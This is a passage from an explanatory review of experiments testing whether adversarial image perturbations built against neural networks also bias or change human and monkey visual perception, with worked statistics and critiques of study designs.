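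The reviewer accepted that the new static images produced chance-level performance, but attributed this to the limits of the eye. On this view, people may miss a pattern because it is too fine to see, rather than because their idea of a robin differs from the network's. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone asks more generally when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in ability. But eyesight can't be the whole explanation. Dujmović and colleagues note that networks also misclassify objects after changes of colour or pose, which people see clearly and ignore.

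### Separating inference from perception

To separate guessing a machine's error from being fooled, an experiment could first ask participants to describe a picture in their own words, before anyone mentions a machine, and let them answer "nothing in particular". It would then ask them to guess the network's label for the same picture. Someone who writes "a smudged 4" and then guesses "7" has inferred the network's error, while someone who writes "7" at the start may have made the same error.

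If the experiment also needs a forced choice, the options should include the true category, which was missing for the digits and photographs in 2019. A separate group of people could supply the wrong labels, and the pictures should be a random sample of what the attack produces, so that the researchers don't pick labels or pictures that favour their hypothesis. The network should choose from the same options as the participants.

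In later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people chose which of two pictures looked more like a cat. People can do this without seeing a cat in either picture, so leaving the machine out of the question is not enough to show that they were fooled.

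## Are people influenced when they can look as long as they like?

Veerabadran and colleagues found a small influence even without a time limit. Their participants compared two altered versions of one photograph and, slightly more than half the time, picked the version a network would have picked. This happened even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a sixteenth of the limit used in 2018.

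### Two versions of one picture

A person with time to look at an altered photograph of an omelette will almost always call it an omelette. The omelette is such strong evidence that it hides any influence the perturbation might have. In 2018 the team weakened that evidence by showing pictures very briefly, and needed large, visible perturbations to find an effect. Elsayed said in his talk that small perturbations were very hard to study in a classification task without a time limit, so the team changed the task.

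In the new task, two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, stay on the screen until the participant answers. The participant might have to choose which version looks more cat-like. Both plainly show the same omelette, which gives no reason to choose either. A participant unaffected by the perturbations would match the network's choice 50% of the time.

The participants worked online, at their own pace, in groups of about 100 for each class or pair of classes. Each person answered 104 questions, eight of which had an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered cat or an unaltered dog looks more cat-like. The researchers ended the session and discarded the data of anyone who got one of these eight wrong, or two in Experiment 4. They asked participants to rely on their own perception, but also told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing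 the same task. Mentioning the machine is a weakness, since Zhou and Firestone had already shown that people can guess a machine's answers to some pictures.

The perturbations came from attacking six networks together, with L-infinity limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Because people at home sit at different distances and angles from their screens, the attack randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture in every round, which favoured perturbations that worked despite these changes.

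### What each comparison rules out

Experiments 2, 3 and 4 used the same task with different pairs of pictures. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's agreement with the network exceeded 50%, across all four sizes.

| Experiment | Example of a pair | Participants | Agreement above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
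| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The question in Experiment 2 is sensible, because one photograph of a cat can look more typical of cats than another. But the perturbation that raises a network's confidence might sharpen the cat, and the one that lowers confidence might blur it. People would then prefer the sharper image just because the cat is clearer.

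In Experiment 3, the two perturbations are mirror images of each other, so they are equal in size and strength. One can still be more visible than the other once added to the photograph, because a pattern that is hard to see against foliage on the left may stand out against sky on the right. In a separate test, people did find the unflipped versions more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not explain people's choices, but the design alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

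Experiment 4 deals with both problems by having participants answer two questions about the same pair. In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picks the sharper or less distorted picture agrees with the network on one question and disagrees on the other, which averages to 50%. Agreement above 50% therefore means that the answers depended on the class in the question. Hidden details may explain some of the errors in 2018, but they cannot explain agreement above 50% here, since covering part of an omelette does not make it more like a cat than a truck.

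The drawback is that the question sounds like nonsense, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways. The result is also limited in how specific it is, because each of the four pairs of targets set an animal against an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A perturbation that suggested fur or curved outlines would favour any animal over any object, even if it contained nothing particular to cats. Elsayed reported that when an early version of the experiment used cat and dog as the two targets, the effect was small and "not very reliable", perhaps because the two animals share features. Experiment 4 is good evidence that people pick up something about the target, but they may pick up only whether it is an animal.

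The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures had produced the effect in Experiment 4, or that people responded more to the most conspicuous perturbations. The pictures that influenced people most also tended to have the most effect on a network the attack had not used. This tendency was weak, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, where 1 would mean that the pictures fell in the same order for people and the network.

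### What 52% means

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already statistically significant at size 2 in all three experiments. At that size in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture on about 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

One way to read the 52% is to suppose that the perturbation decides a fraction p of the trials and that people guess on the rest, getting half of those right. Then

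agreement = p + ½(1 − p) = ½ + ½p,

so p = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. The perturbation would decide about one trial in 25. By the same formula, it would decide about 71% of the network's choices.

The perturbation might instead nudge every choice slightly. In the equal-noise model from signal detection theory, 52% agreement means that the two versions differ in their evidence for "cat" by about 0.07 standard deviations of the noise in a single look. The percentage alone does not show whether the perturbation decides a few choices or slightly influences all of them.

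An effect this small can be reliable because there were so many trials. If each participant saw the four sizes equally often, each answered 24 questions about size 2. Someone guessing on all 24 will typically score about 10 percentage points above or below 50%, so a 2-point effect can't be detected from one person's score. Averaged over 389 people, the typical error falls to about half a point, well below 2 points. The paper's statistics fit this calculation. The average at size 2 was 0.18 standard deviations above chance, which is 1.8 points if the standard deviation between participants was 10 points.

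Veerabadran and colleagues accept that inattention may explain some of the gap between people and networks, since a distracted participant scores 50%, but they think its effect is small. If people had ignored the pictures on a tenth of the trials, the perturbation would still have determined their choices on only about 4.4% of the others. The researchers give more weight to four differences between human vision and the networks they attacked. People learn from richer experience than collections of photographs, use their vision for much more than naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the visual cortex. The researchers cite studies in which networks became more robust when engineers made them more like human vision in one of these ways, but their own experiments tested none of the four differences.

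As of late 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct repeat of these experiments, successful or not, so the evidence from comparisons without a time limit still comes from a single team. It is fairly strong for one team's work, because three designs with different weaknesses gave similar results in more than a thousand people. The data are public, and *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed only picture credits and references.

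### Do some networks influence people more?

The researchers also asked whether the kind of network used to make the perturbations matters. A convolutional network, whose design was inspired by the visual cortex, slides small filters across the picture and builds larger features out of neighbouring smaller ones. A self-attention network, or vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. If people respond to perturbations because convolutional networks are built somewhat like the brain, perturbations made with those networks should influence people more.

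The team made perturbations with two convolutional networks and, separately, two self-attention networks. All four learned from the same photographs, and the two kinds were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%). In a version of Experiment 4, people agreed with the convolutional networks on 51.5% of trials and with the self-attention networks on 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

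Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards the same class, such as "cat", by a different kind of network, with a limit of 16. They chose the version made with the self-attention networks more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

This is by far the largest effect in the four experiments, but it lacks the safeguard that makes Experiment 4 convincing. Both versions targeted the same class, so there was no second question to which the other version was the predicted answer. If people tend to choose the picture with more visible structure whatever class they are asked about, they would choose the self-attention version every time. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but they found a difference in structure. It would be fairer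 to also ask people which version looks more like an unrelated class, such as a truck. If they still preferred the self-attention version, the preference would have little to do with cats.

The structural difference is in the edges. The researchers smoothed each perturbation, ran a standard edge detector on it and counted the pieces of edge. Self-attention perturbations had more edge pieces, which often followed outlines in the original photograph. The larger the difference in edge count between the two versions, the more people tended to prefer the one with more edges. But the correlation was only 0.16, so edge count accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how strongly people preferred one version.

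Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do. They tested this with mixed pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin. The self-attention networks followed the shape in 46.9% of their decisions and the convolutional networks in 41.7%, a modest difference. People follow the shape far more often than either.

Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that its pictures spread the misleading texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A common convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a grid of small squares and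 shuffling them. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may destroy more of the information that distinguishes categories than smoothing does. When they compared blurring with warping at matched levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

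Other studies disagree about which of the two kinds of network is more like people. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that vision transformers matched people's overall pattern of responses better than convolutional networks did. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) computed small untargeted perturbations for 283 networks and checked whether the changes fell on the parts of each picture that people consider important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. Attacks on convolutional networks fell on those parts more than attacks on vision transformers did. The study didn't test whether the perturbations influence people, so it doesn't contradict Experiment 5, but it does make it harder to say that self-attention networks see more as people do.

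It is more certain that both kinds of network produced perturbations that influenced people. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that the influence cannot depend mainly on a network's resemblance to the anatomy of the visual cortex. They attribute it to "higher-order statistics" of natural images, which are regularities in the way many pixels vary together, as in a contour or a patch of fur, rather than simple properties such as average brightness. On this view, people and networks learn the same regularities because they learn from pictures of the same world. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination. They did not identify the regularities, or add and remove them to see whether people's choices changed.

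### Fooled, biased or neither?

A participant who picks one omelette as "more cat-like" has not misclassified it, because they never say it is a cat. People made relatively few errors, even at size 16, when the researchers asked them to identify single altered pictures. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also found that people's category reports stay highly stable under small perturbations made with ordinary networks. A network given the same kind of picture prefers the predicted version in a comparison and also misclassifies it, whereas in people only the comparison changes.

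Both results can hold under the equal-noise model. A difference of 0.07 standard deviations produces 52% agreement when nothing else separates the two pictures. If a person recognises the clean omelette 99.9% of the time, and the whole 0.07 counts against "omelette", the error rate would rise from 0.10% to about 0.13%, or one extra mistake in roughly 4,000 viewings.

Descriptions of the research often blur this distinction. Bartoldson and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments among those showing people are "fooled", but then write that pictures made with ordinary networks fool people only when time is limited. The 2023 experiments used ordinary networks and no time limit, so the second statement is right only if biasing people's comparisons does not count as fooling them.

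The paper calls this effect a "bias", which is accurate in the statistical sense because the choices departed from 50% in a predictable direction. In everyday use, though, "bias" implies error, and it is not clear that these participants were wrong. If one of two tins of grey paint contains a drop of blue, a customer who picks that tin as the bluer one is right, even if the choice felt like a guess. Similarly, if a perturbation adds a trace of something cat-like to a picture of an omelette, the altered picture is the more cat-like of the two. People's own judgments are the only standard of cat-likeness to check this against.

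Elsayed and Mozer similarly suggest that a viewer sees a vase of flowers while some activity in the brain signals "a hint of cat". Psychologists have found many cases in which forced choices reveal information that people cannot report. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they cannot see a line but do better than chance when they must guess whether it is horizontal or vertical.

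Some of the pictures altered at size 16 have visible marks that a patient viewer could compare, so participants may have looked for clues and reasoned their way to an answer, as Dujmović and colleagues think people did with the pictures from 2019. This is less likely at size 2, where the pictures look virtually identical and participants typically felt that they were choosing at random. But the choice also tests whether people can tell the versions apart, and a score of 52% means that, as a group, they could do so very slightly. The changes were therefore not strictly imperceptible, although they would easily meet the common standard that treats anything below 75% correct as under the threshold.

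"Sensitive" may be the most accurate word for human vision here. The experiments show that it registers something that networks use as evidence for a category. This sensitivity would be a bias in the everyday sense if it swayed a decision to which it was irrelevant, such as whether a blurred animal in a security photograph is a cat or a dog. The 2018 experiment came closest to testing that, but it allowed perturbations of up to size 32. Nobody has shown that a perturbation of size 2 changes how people classify even an ambiguous picture.

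People and networks can also be sensitive to the same perturbations and still divide images into categories differently. The comparisons therefore don't establish what Elsayed concluded in his talk, that the "decision boundary" of human vision, the line between one category and another, was surprisingly similar to that of a group of convolutional networks. Reznik and colleagues make the same objection to inferring shared boundaries from the fact that perturbations transfer. They also tested 17 adversarially trained networks on pictures designed to make other networks disagree. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, well above chance but clearly below the 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

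### Small effects on large audiences

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that somebody could use such perturbations to influence people outside the laboratory. They argue that even if the effect on each person is weak, it could be reliable across a population, and a program can alter any number of pictures automatically. An attacker can design the perturbation for a chosen effect while making it look like ordinary image noise. They give the example of a politician's photograph. Their results suggest that an attacker could make it seem slightly more cat-like, but don't show whether one could make the politician seem more trustworthy.

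Suppose an attacker could do this, with an effect as large as the one at size 2. If a million people liked two candidates equally, 520,000 instead of 500,000 would choose the one whose picture had been altered. Most people, though, prefer one candidate. If each person already had a 95% chance of choosing the candidate in the altered picture, the same influence would raise it to about 95.5% in the equal-noise model, adding 5,000 choices per million. That could still matter in a very close contest, but both figures assume that the influence lasts from when people see the picture until they choose.

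The experiments give little support for that assumption. Participants could compare the pictures while they answered, and the question told them which quality to look for. Someone scrolling past a photograph has no second version to compare it with and no reason to think about trustworthiness. The participants all lived in North America, and the researchers did not record their age or sex, so it is unknown whether some groups are more susceptible than others. Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not test any practical use. Such a test would show each person one version of a face, ask for a trustworthiness rating some time later, and compare the average ratings for each version across thousands of people.

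## Can a small change make people see a different object?

People often report a different object after a fairly small change to a photograph, if the change comes from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures of animals so that most answers named an animal they had chosen in advance, such as a cat when the original showed a dog. Viewers had 200 milliseconds to look, about three times as long as in 2018. But the changes were large enough that the pictures may no longer have shown the original animal.

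### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Faint patterns that mean little to people may change an ordinary network's answer. Adversarial training makes a network insensitive to many of these patterns, so an attacker has to alter features the network still relies on, such as an outline or a patch of fur. If people rely on the same features, the perturbation should affect them too.

To test this, Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained to resist perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1, 3 or 10 on the 0 to 1 scale. The researchers attacked each version with the repeated gradient method, using both untargeted perturbations and ones targeted at a particular wrong animal.

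The 119 participants worked online. In each trial, a picture about 6 degrees wide appeared in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, with no mask. Participants then pressed one of nine buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), with no time limit. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle instead, which let the researchers estimate how often each person answered without looking and correct for it.

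The most effective perturbations came from the network trained with a limit of 3. When its untargeted perturbations had an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. The pictures could simply have become unrecognisable, since someone guessing among nine answers would miss the original 89% of the time. The targeted perturbations are better evidence that people saw something else. At the same size, people named the chosen target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

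Other changes of the same size did almost nothing. Perturbations from the ordinary network did not make people more likely to report the target, and they hardly increased errors. Random noise with a norm of 30 raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), the published version of the paper. Gaziv and colleagues also blended in a photograph of the target animal. Two photographs in their collection are typically about 130 apart, so a limit of 30 allows a blend of roughly 23%. People shown these blends did not report the target more often than usual.

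The effect persisted when people had longer to look. In a follow-up that varied the display time, people made about as many errors after 800 milliseconds as after 200. However, the follow-up used untargeted perturbations with a norm of 20, so it does not establish that the 60% rate for chosen targets would also persist with longer viewing.

The starting picture also mattered little. When the researchers began with arbitrary photographs from the internet, social media and a smartphone, people chose the target 55% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because an arbitrary photograph may not show any of the nine animals. Someone who recognised a street scene would still have had to press an animal button, as in the 2018 condition with no right answer. Pictures that began as pure noise had the highest rate, 70%, even though some did not look convincingly like their targets. The result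 for photographs of the nine animals is the most informative, because the correct answer was available and people usually did not choose it.

### How small is an L2 norm of 30?

The studies of human viewers set their limits in different norms, so the limits must be converted before they can be compared. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures had 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Dividing an L2 norm by √150,528, or about 388, gives the root-mean-square change per value. A norm of 30 therefore corresponds to a typical change of 0.077, or about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. If no value may change by more than 0.01, the L2 norm can be at most 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9.

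| Where the limit comes from | Limit (0 to 1 scale) | Root-mean-square change | L2 norm over 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest size | L-infinity 0.008 | At most 0.008 | At most 3.0 |
| Crocodile conjecture | L-infinity 0.01 | At most 0.01 | At most 3.9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest size | L-infinity 0.063 | At most 0.063 | At most 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main results | L2 30 | 0.077 | 30 |
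| Elsayed and colleagues, main conditions | L-infinity 0.125 | At most 0.125 | At most 49 |

For an L-infinity limit, the last two columns show only an upper bound, because many values may change by less than the limit allows. So the 2018 perturbations may have been larger or smaller overall than those of Gaziv and colleagues.

An L2 limit also lets an attacker concentrate the change in one part of the picture, which an L-infinity limit prevents. With an L2 limit of 30, an attacker who alters only a tenth of the picture can change the values there by about 0.24 on average, or 62 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is enough to draw a clearly visible ear or beak.

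Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a low norm because random noise of that size barely affects recognition, and because different photographs are usually much further apart. They do not mean that the change is hard to see. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe perturbations from an earlier study, with norms of 21 to 43, as clearly visible to people.

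### Does any experiment refute the crocodile conjecture?

No experiment has yet tested the crocodile conjecture on the terms that *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* sets out. Those terms require people to misname an object after looking directly at it for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.01.

The 2018 experiment used perturbations more than twelve times the limit and showed the images too briefly. The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used were within the limit, and their participants had unlimited time. But the participants chose which of two pictures was more cat-like and did not say what either one showed.

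Gaziv and colleagues come closest on the task. Their participants had 200 milliseconds to see the object, were asked to name it, and often chose a very different animal, although the pictures were wider than the fovea. But the perturbations were too large for the conjecture. The typical change was 0.077, so at least one value must have changed by at least that much, and the L2 norm was almost eight times the conjecture's limit.

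Their results at smaller sizes are consistent with the conjecture. For the most effective network, the share of answers that named the target did not pass 10% until the norm reached about 9, more than twice 3.9. But Gaziv and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound on human sensitivity, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision and a better model might produce smaller changes that work.

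### Has the viewer made a mistake?

Whether these pictures count as adversarial examples for people depends on which label is treated as correct, because "cat" is the right answer if the perturbation has turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

A change within the limit can make people see a different object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry. These edits had L2 norms of only 19 and 22, and a viewer who then reports a pineapple has not been fooled. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that any limit above 20 lets an attacker paste in another object without a model of the brain or of behaviour.

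In 2018, the hurried answers were called mistakes mainly because people with more time still saw the original animal. That evidence is missing here, because longer displays did not restore the original answers and nobody reported asking people to examine the pictures without a time limit. If careful viewers also see a cat, it is more accurate to say that the picture was repainted than that the viewers were fooled. A 60% success rate suggests that many pictures convinced only some viewers, so the better description may vary from picture to picture.

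Whether people are fooled by a changed image or correctly see a different object matters for engineering. Bartoldson and colleagues observe that images which fool the best networks also fool people, and take this as support for the view that making networks more human-like will not solve the problem of adversarial examples. That argument works only if the people are wrong. If the change has turned a dog into a cat, a network that changes its answer is correct and does not need fixing.

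The result is surprising even if the method only repaints the picture. A person pasting a pineapple into a photograph has to know what a pineapple looks like and where to put it, but Gaziv and colleagues' method needed no human guidance. It could start from almost any photograph and change it toward any of several target categories. For nine new animals that were not among the original answers, including koalas and octopuses, the effect was weaker but still specific to the target. Pictures that people place in different categories are therefore closer together than tests with random noise had suggested.

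### Neurons that respond to smaller changes

Recordings from monkeys show that some cells in the visual system respond to much smaller perturbations. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. The electrode at each site picked up the activity of a few neighbouring neurons.

Since nobody can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, they attacked a model of it. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the recorded responses, computed perturbations for each site in the model, showed the results to the monkey, and used its responses to improve the model for the next day. After six days of this, they calculated each site's sensitivity as

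sensitivity(ε) = (1/σ) × average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ].

Here r is the site's firing rate, x is a clean picture, and δ is the perturbation. Dividing by σ, which is how much the site's response normally varies between clean pictures, makes neurons comparable with network units.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, as most researchers would have expected, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The figure for the monkey is a minimum, because the attack used an imperfect model. As the model improved between the second day and the sixth, the measured effect at a norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold.

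Perturbations with a norm of roughly 2.5 to 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture that normally drew little or no response as to pictures from its preferred category. At a norm of 10, the average firing rate reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like anything from those categories, so one site's response is a poor guide to what the animal sees.

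Guo and colleagues also tested whether people notice such changes. Fifty participants saw two pictures in succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether they were identical. When the perturbation had a norm of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That score does not guarantee that the perturbation leaves people's category answers alone. Suppose a viewer would call the clean picture a cat with probability p and the altered one a cat with probability q, and answers "different" whenever the two category answers differ. If each answer is independent, the viewer's accuracy is

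½ + ½(p − q)².

A score of 51% is therefore compatible with a shift of up to 14 percentage points in category answers. If people had instead had to pick the altered picture from a pair, 51% would have been compatible with a shift of at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues did not ask people to name the objects, so nobody knows whether there was any shift.

They describe their findings as an apparent paradox, because recognition seems stable while the neurons behind it do not. Perhaps recognition is less stable than it seems, and researchers have not yet found the pictures that would disrupt it. Or the brain may correct the error by combining signals from many neurons. An attack on one site may not affect the others, and the animal can still recognise a dog if most sites respond as usual.

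In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested how selectively a perturbation can act on these neurons. They recorded from three macaques, usually at about ten sites at a time. On the first day they fitted a model to the sites' responses, and on the second they showed the animals pictures designed to raise activity at some sites without changing it at the rest. In four of the experiments, activity moved in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, about two and a half times the unwanted change. The model had predicted a larger effect with less unwanted change.

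The researchers described the perturbations as "nearly imperceptible to the naked eye", but this was their own impression. They did not test whether the perturbations could be detected or whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to much the same perception, which would resolve the paradox if true.

### Predictions from human brain scans

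The evidence from people's brains is less direct. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 unaltered pictures. They fitted networks to predict activity in brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, and then attacked the fitted models.

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 5 was below the threshold at which people detected noise in a pilot experiment, but it greatly changed the predictions of models built on ordinary networks. The predictions of models built on adversarially trained networks changed less. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger perturbations, those from the adversarially trained networks produced visible changes that made sense. For example, a perturbation designed to raise the predicted response of the face area made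 the picture look more like a face.

McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so their results apply only to the models so far. They treat the large swings in the ordinary models as a fault because they assume the brain would hardly respond to such small changes. The monkey recordings make that assumption less safe, although a brain scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does and could stay steady even when responses at single sites change.

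| Study | What the researchers measured | What remains a prediction or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Firing at 21 sites in one monkey, and people's ability to notice the smallest changes | Whether a monkey or a person would see a different object |
| Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues | Firing at small groups of sites in three monkeys | Whether the changes are visible, and whether they alter perception |
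| McNeal and Ratan Murty | How well people detect noise, in a pilot experiment (the scans of unaltered pictures already existed) | Every effect of the perturbations on the human brain |

### Why transfer does not show shared categories

The same perturbations move both adversarially trained networks and people from "dog" to "cat", although the change must be about twice as large for people. This doesn't show that the networks divide pictures into categories much as people do, because one perturbation can move a picture across two quite different category boundaries.

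Suppose two numbers describe a picture, t for cat-like texture and s for cat-like shape. A network answers "cat" when t is above 1, and a person answers "cat" when t + s is above 2. Otherwise, both answer "dog". An attacker who starts with a clear dog, at t = 0 and s = 0, and raises t to 3 changes both answers, so the attack transfers. But only the network calls a picture with t = 1.5 and s = 0 a cat, and only the person calls one with t = 0 and s = 3 a cat. A transfer experiment would miss the second kind of disagreement, because it tests only pictures that the network already calls cats.

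Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures designed to make neural networks disagree. They took four adversarially trained networks, two at a time, and adjusted the inputs to an image generator until the two networks confidently gave different answers. People then chose between those answers.

Each network predicted individual viewers' choices no better than chance (48.6 to 51.3% of the time) on the pictures made to expose its flaws. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted those choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Human indecision cannot explain the networks' poor results, because they did no better on pictures that all ten viewers had classified alike, matching people 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

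The design explains part of this. Two networks gave opposite answers to every picture and people had only those two answers to choose from, so each choice agreed with exactly one network. Average agreement across the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, but individual networks could still have agreed with people much more or less often. When Reznik and colleagues simulated what would happen if one of the networks categorised as people do, that network matched the simulated choices 85.5 to 87.9% of the time. None of the networks matched people's actual choices that often.

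Networks that played no part in making a given picture provide a fairer measure of general similarity, since nothing forces their average towards 50%. The original four matched people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other networks, and 17 further networks scored between 60.7 and 73.2%. These networks share a good deal with human vision, enough for some perturbations to transfer, but their scores are well below the 85.9% that other people's majority answers achieved on the same pictures. Among the 17, the networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

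Adversarial training gives little reason to expect closer agreement. It keeps a network's answers stable only for images very close to its training photographs, and doesn't directly determine where the boundaries between categories should fall further away, which is where Reznik and colleagues' pictures came from. Their networks were also trained under a different norm from Gaziv and colleagues' networks, so the experiment doesn't test the networks used to change people's answers. It does rule out treating robustness itself as evidence of human-like categories.

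Reznik and colleagues also raise the possibility that each person's visual system has weaknesses of its own, as each network does. An attack computed for a network would exploit only the weaknesses that people share with it. Nobody can yet compute an attack for a particular person, so it is unknown how small a change would make that person see a different object.
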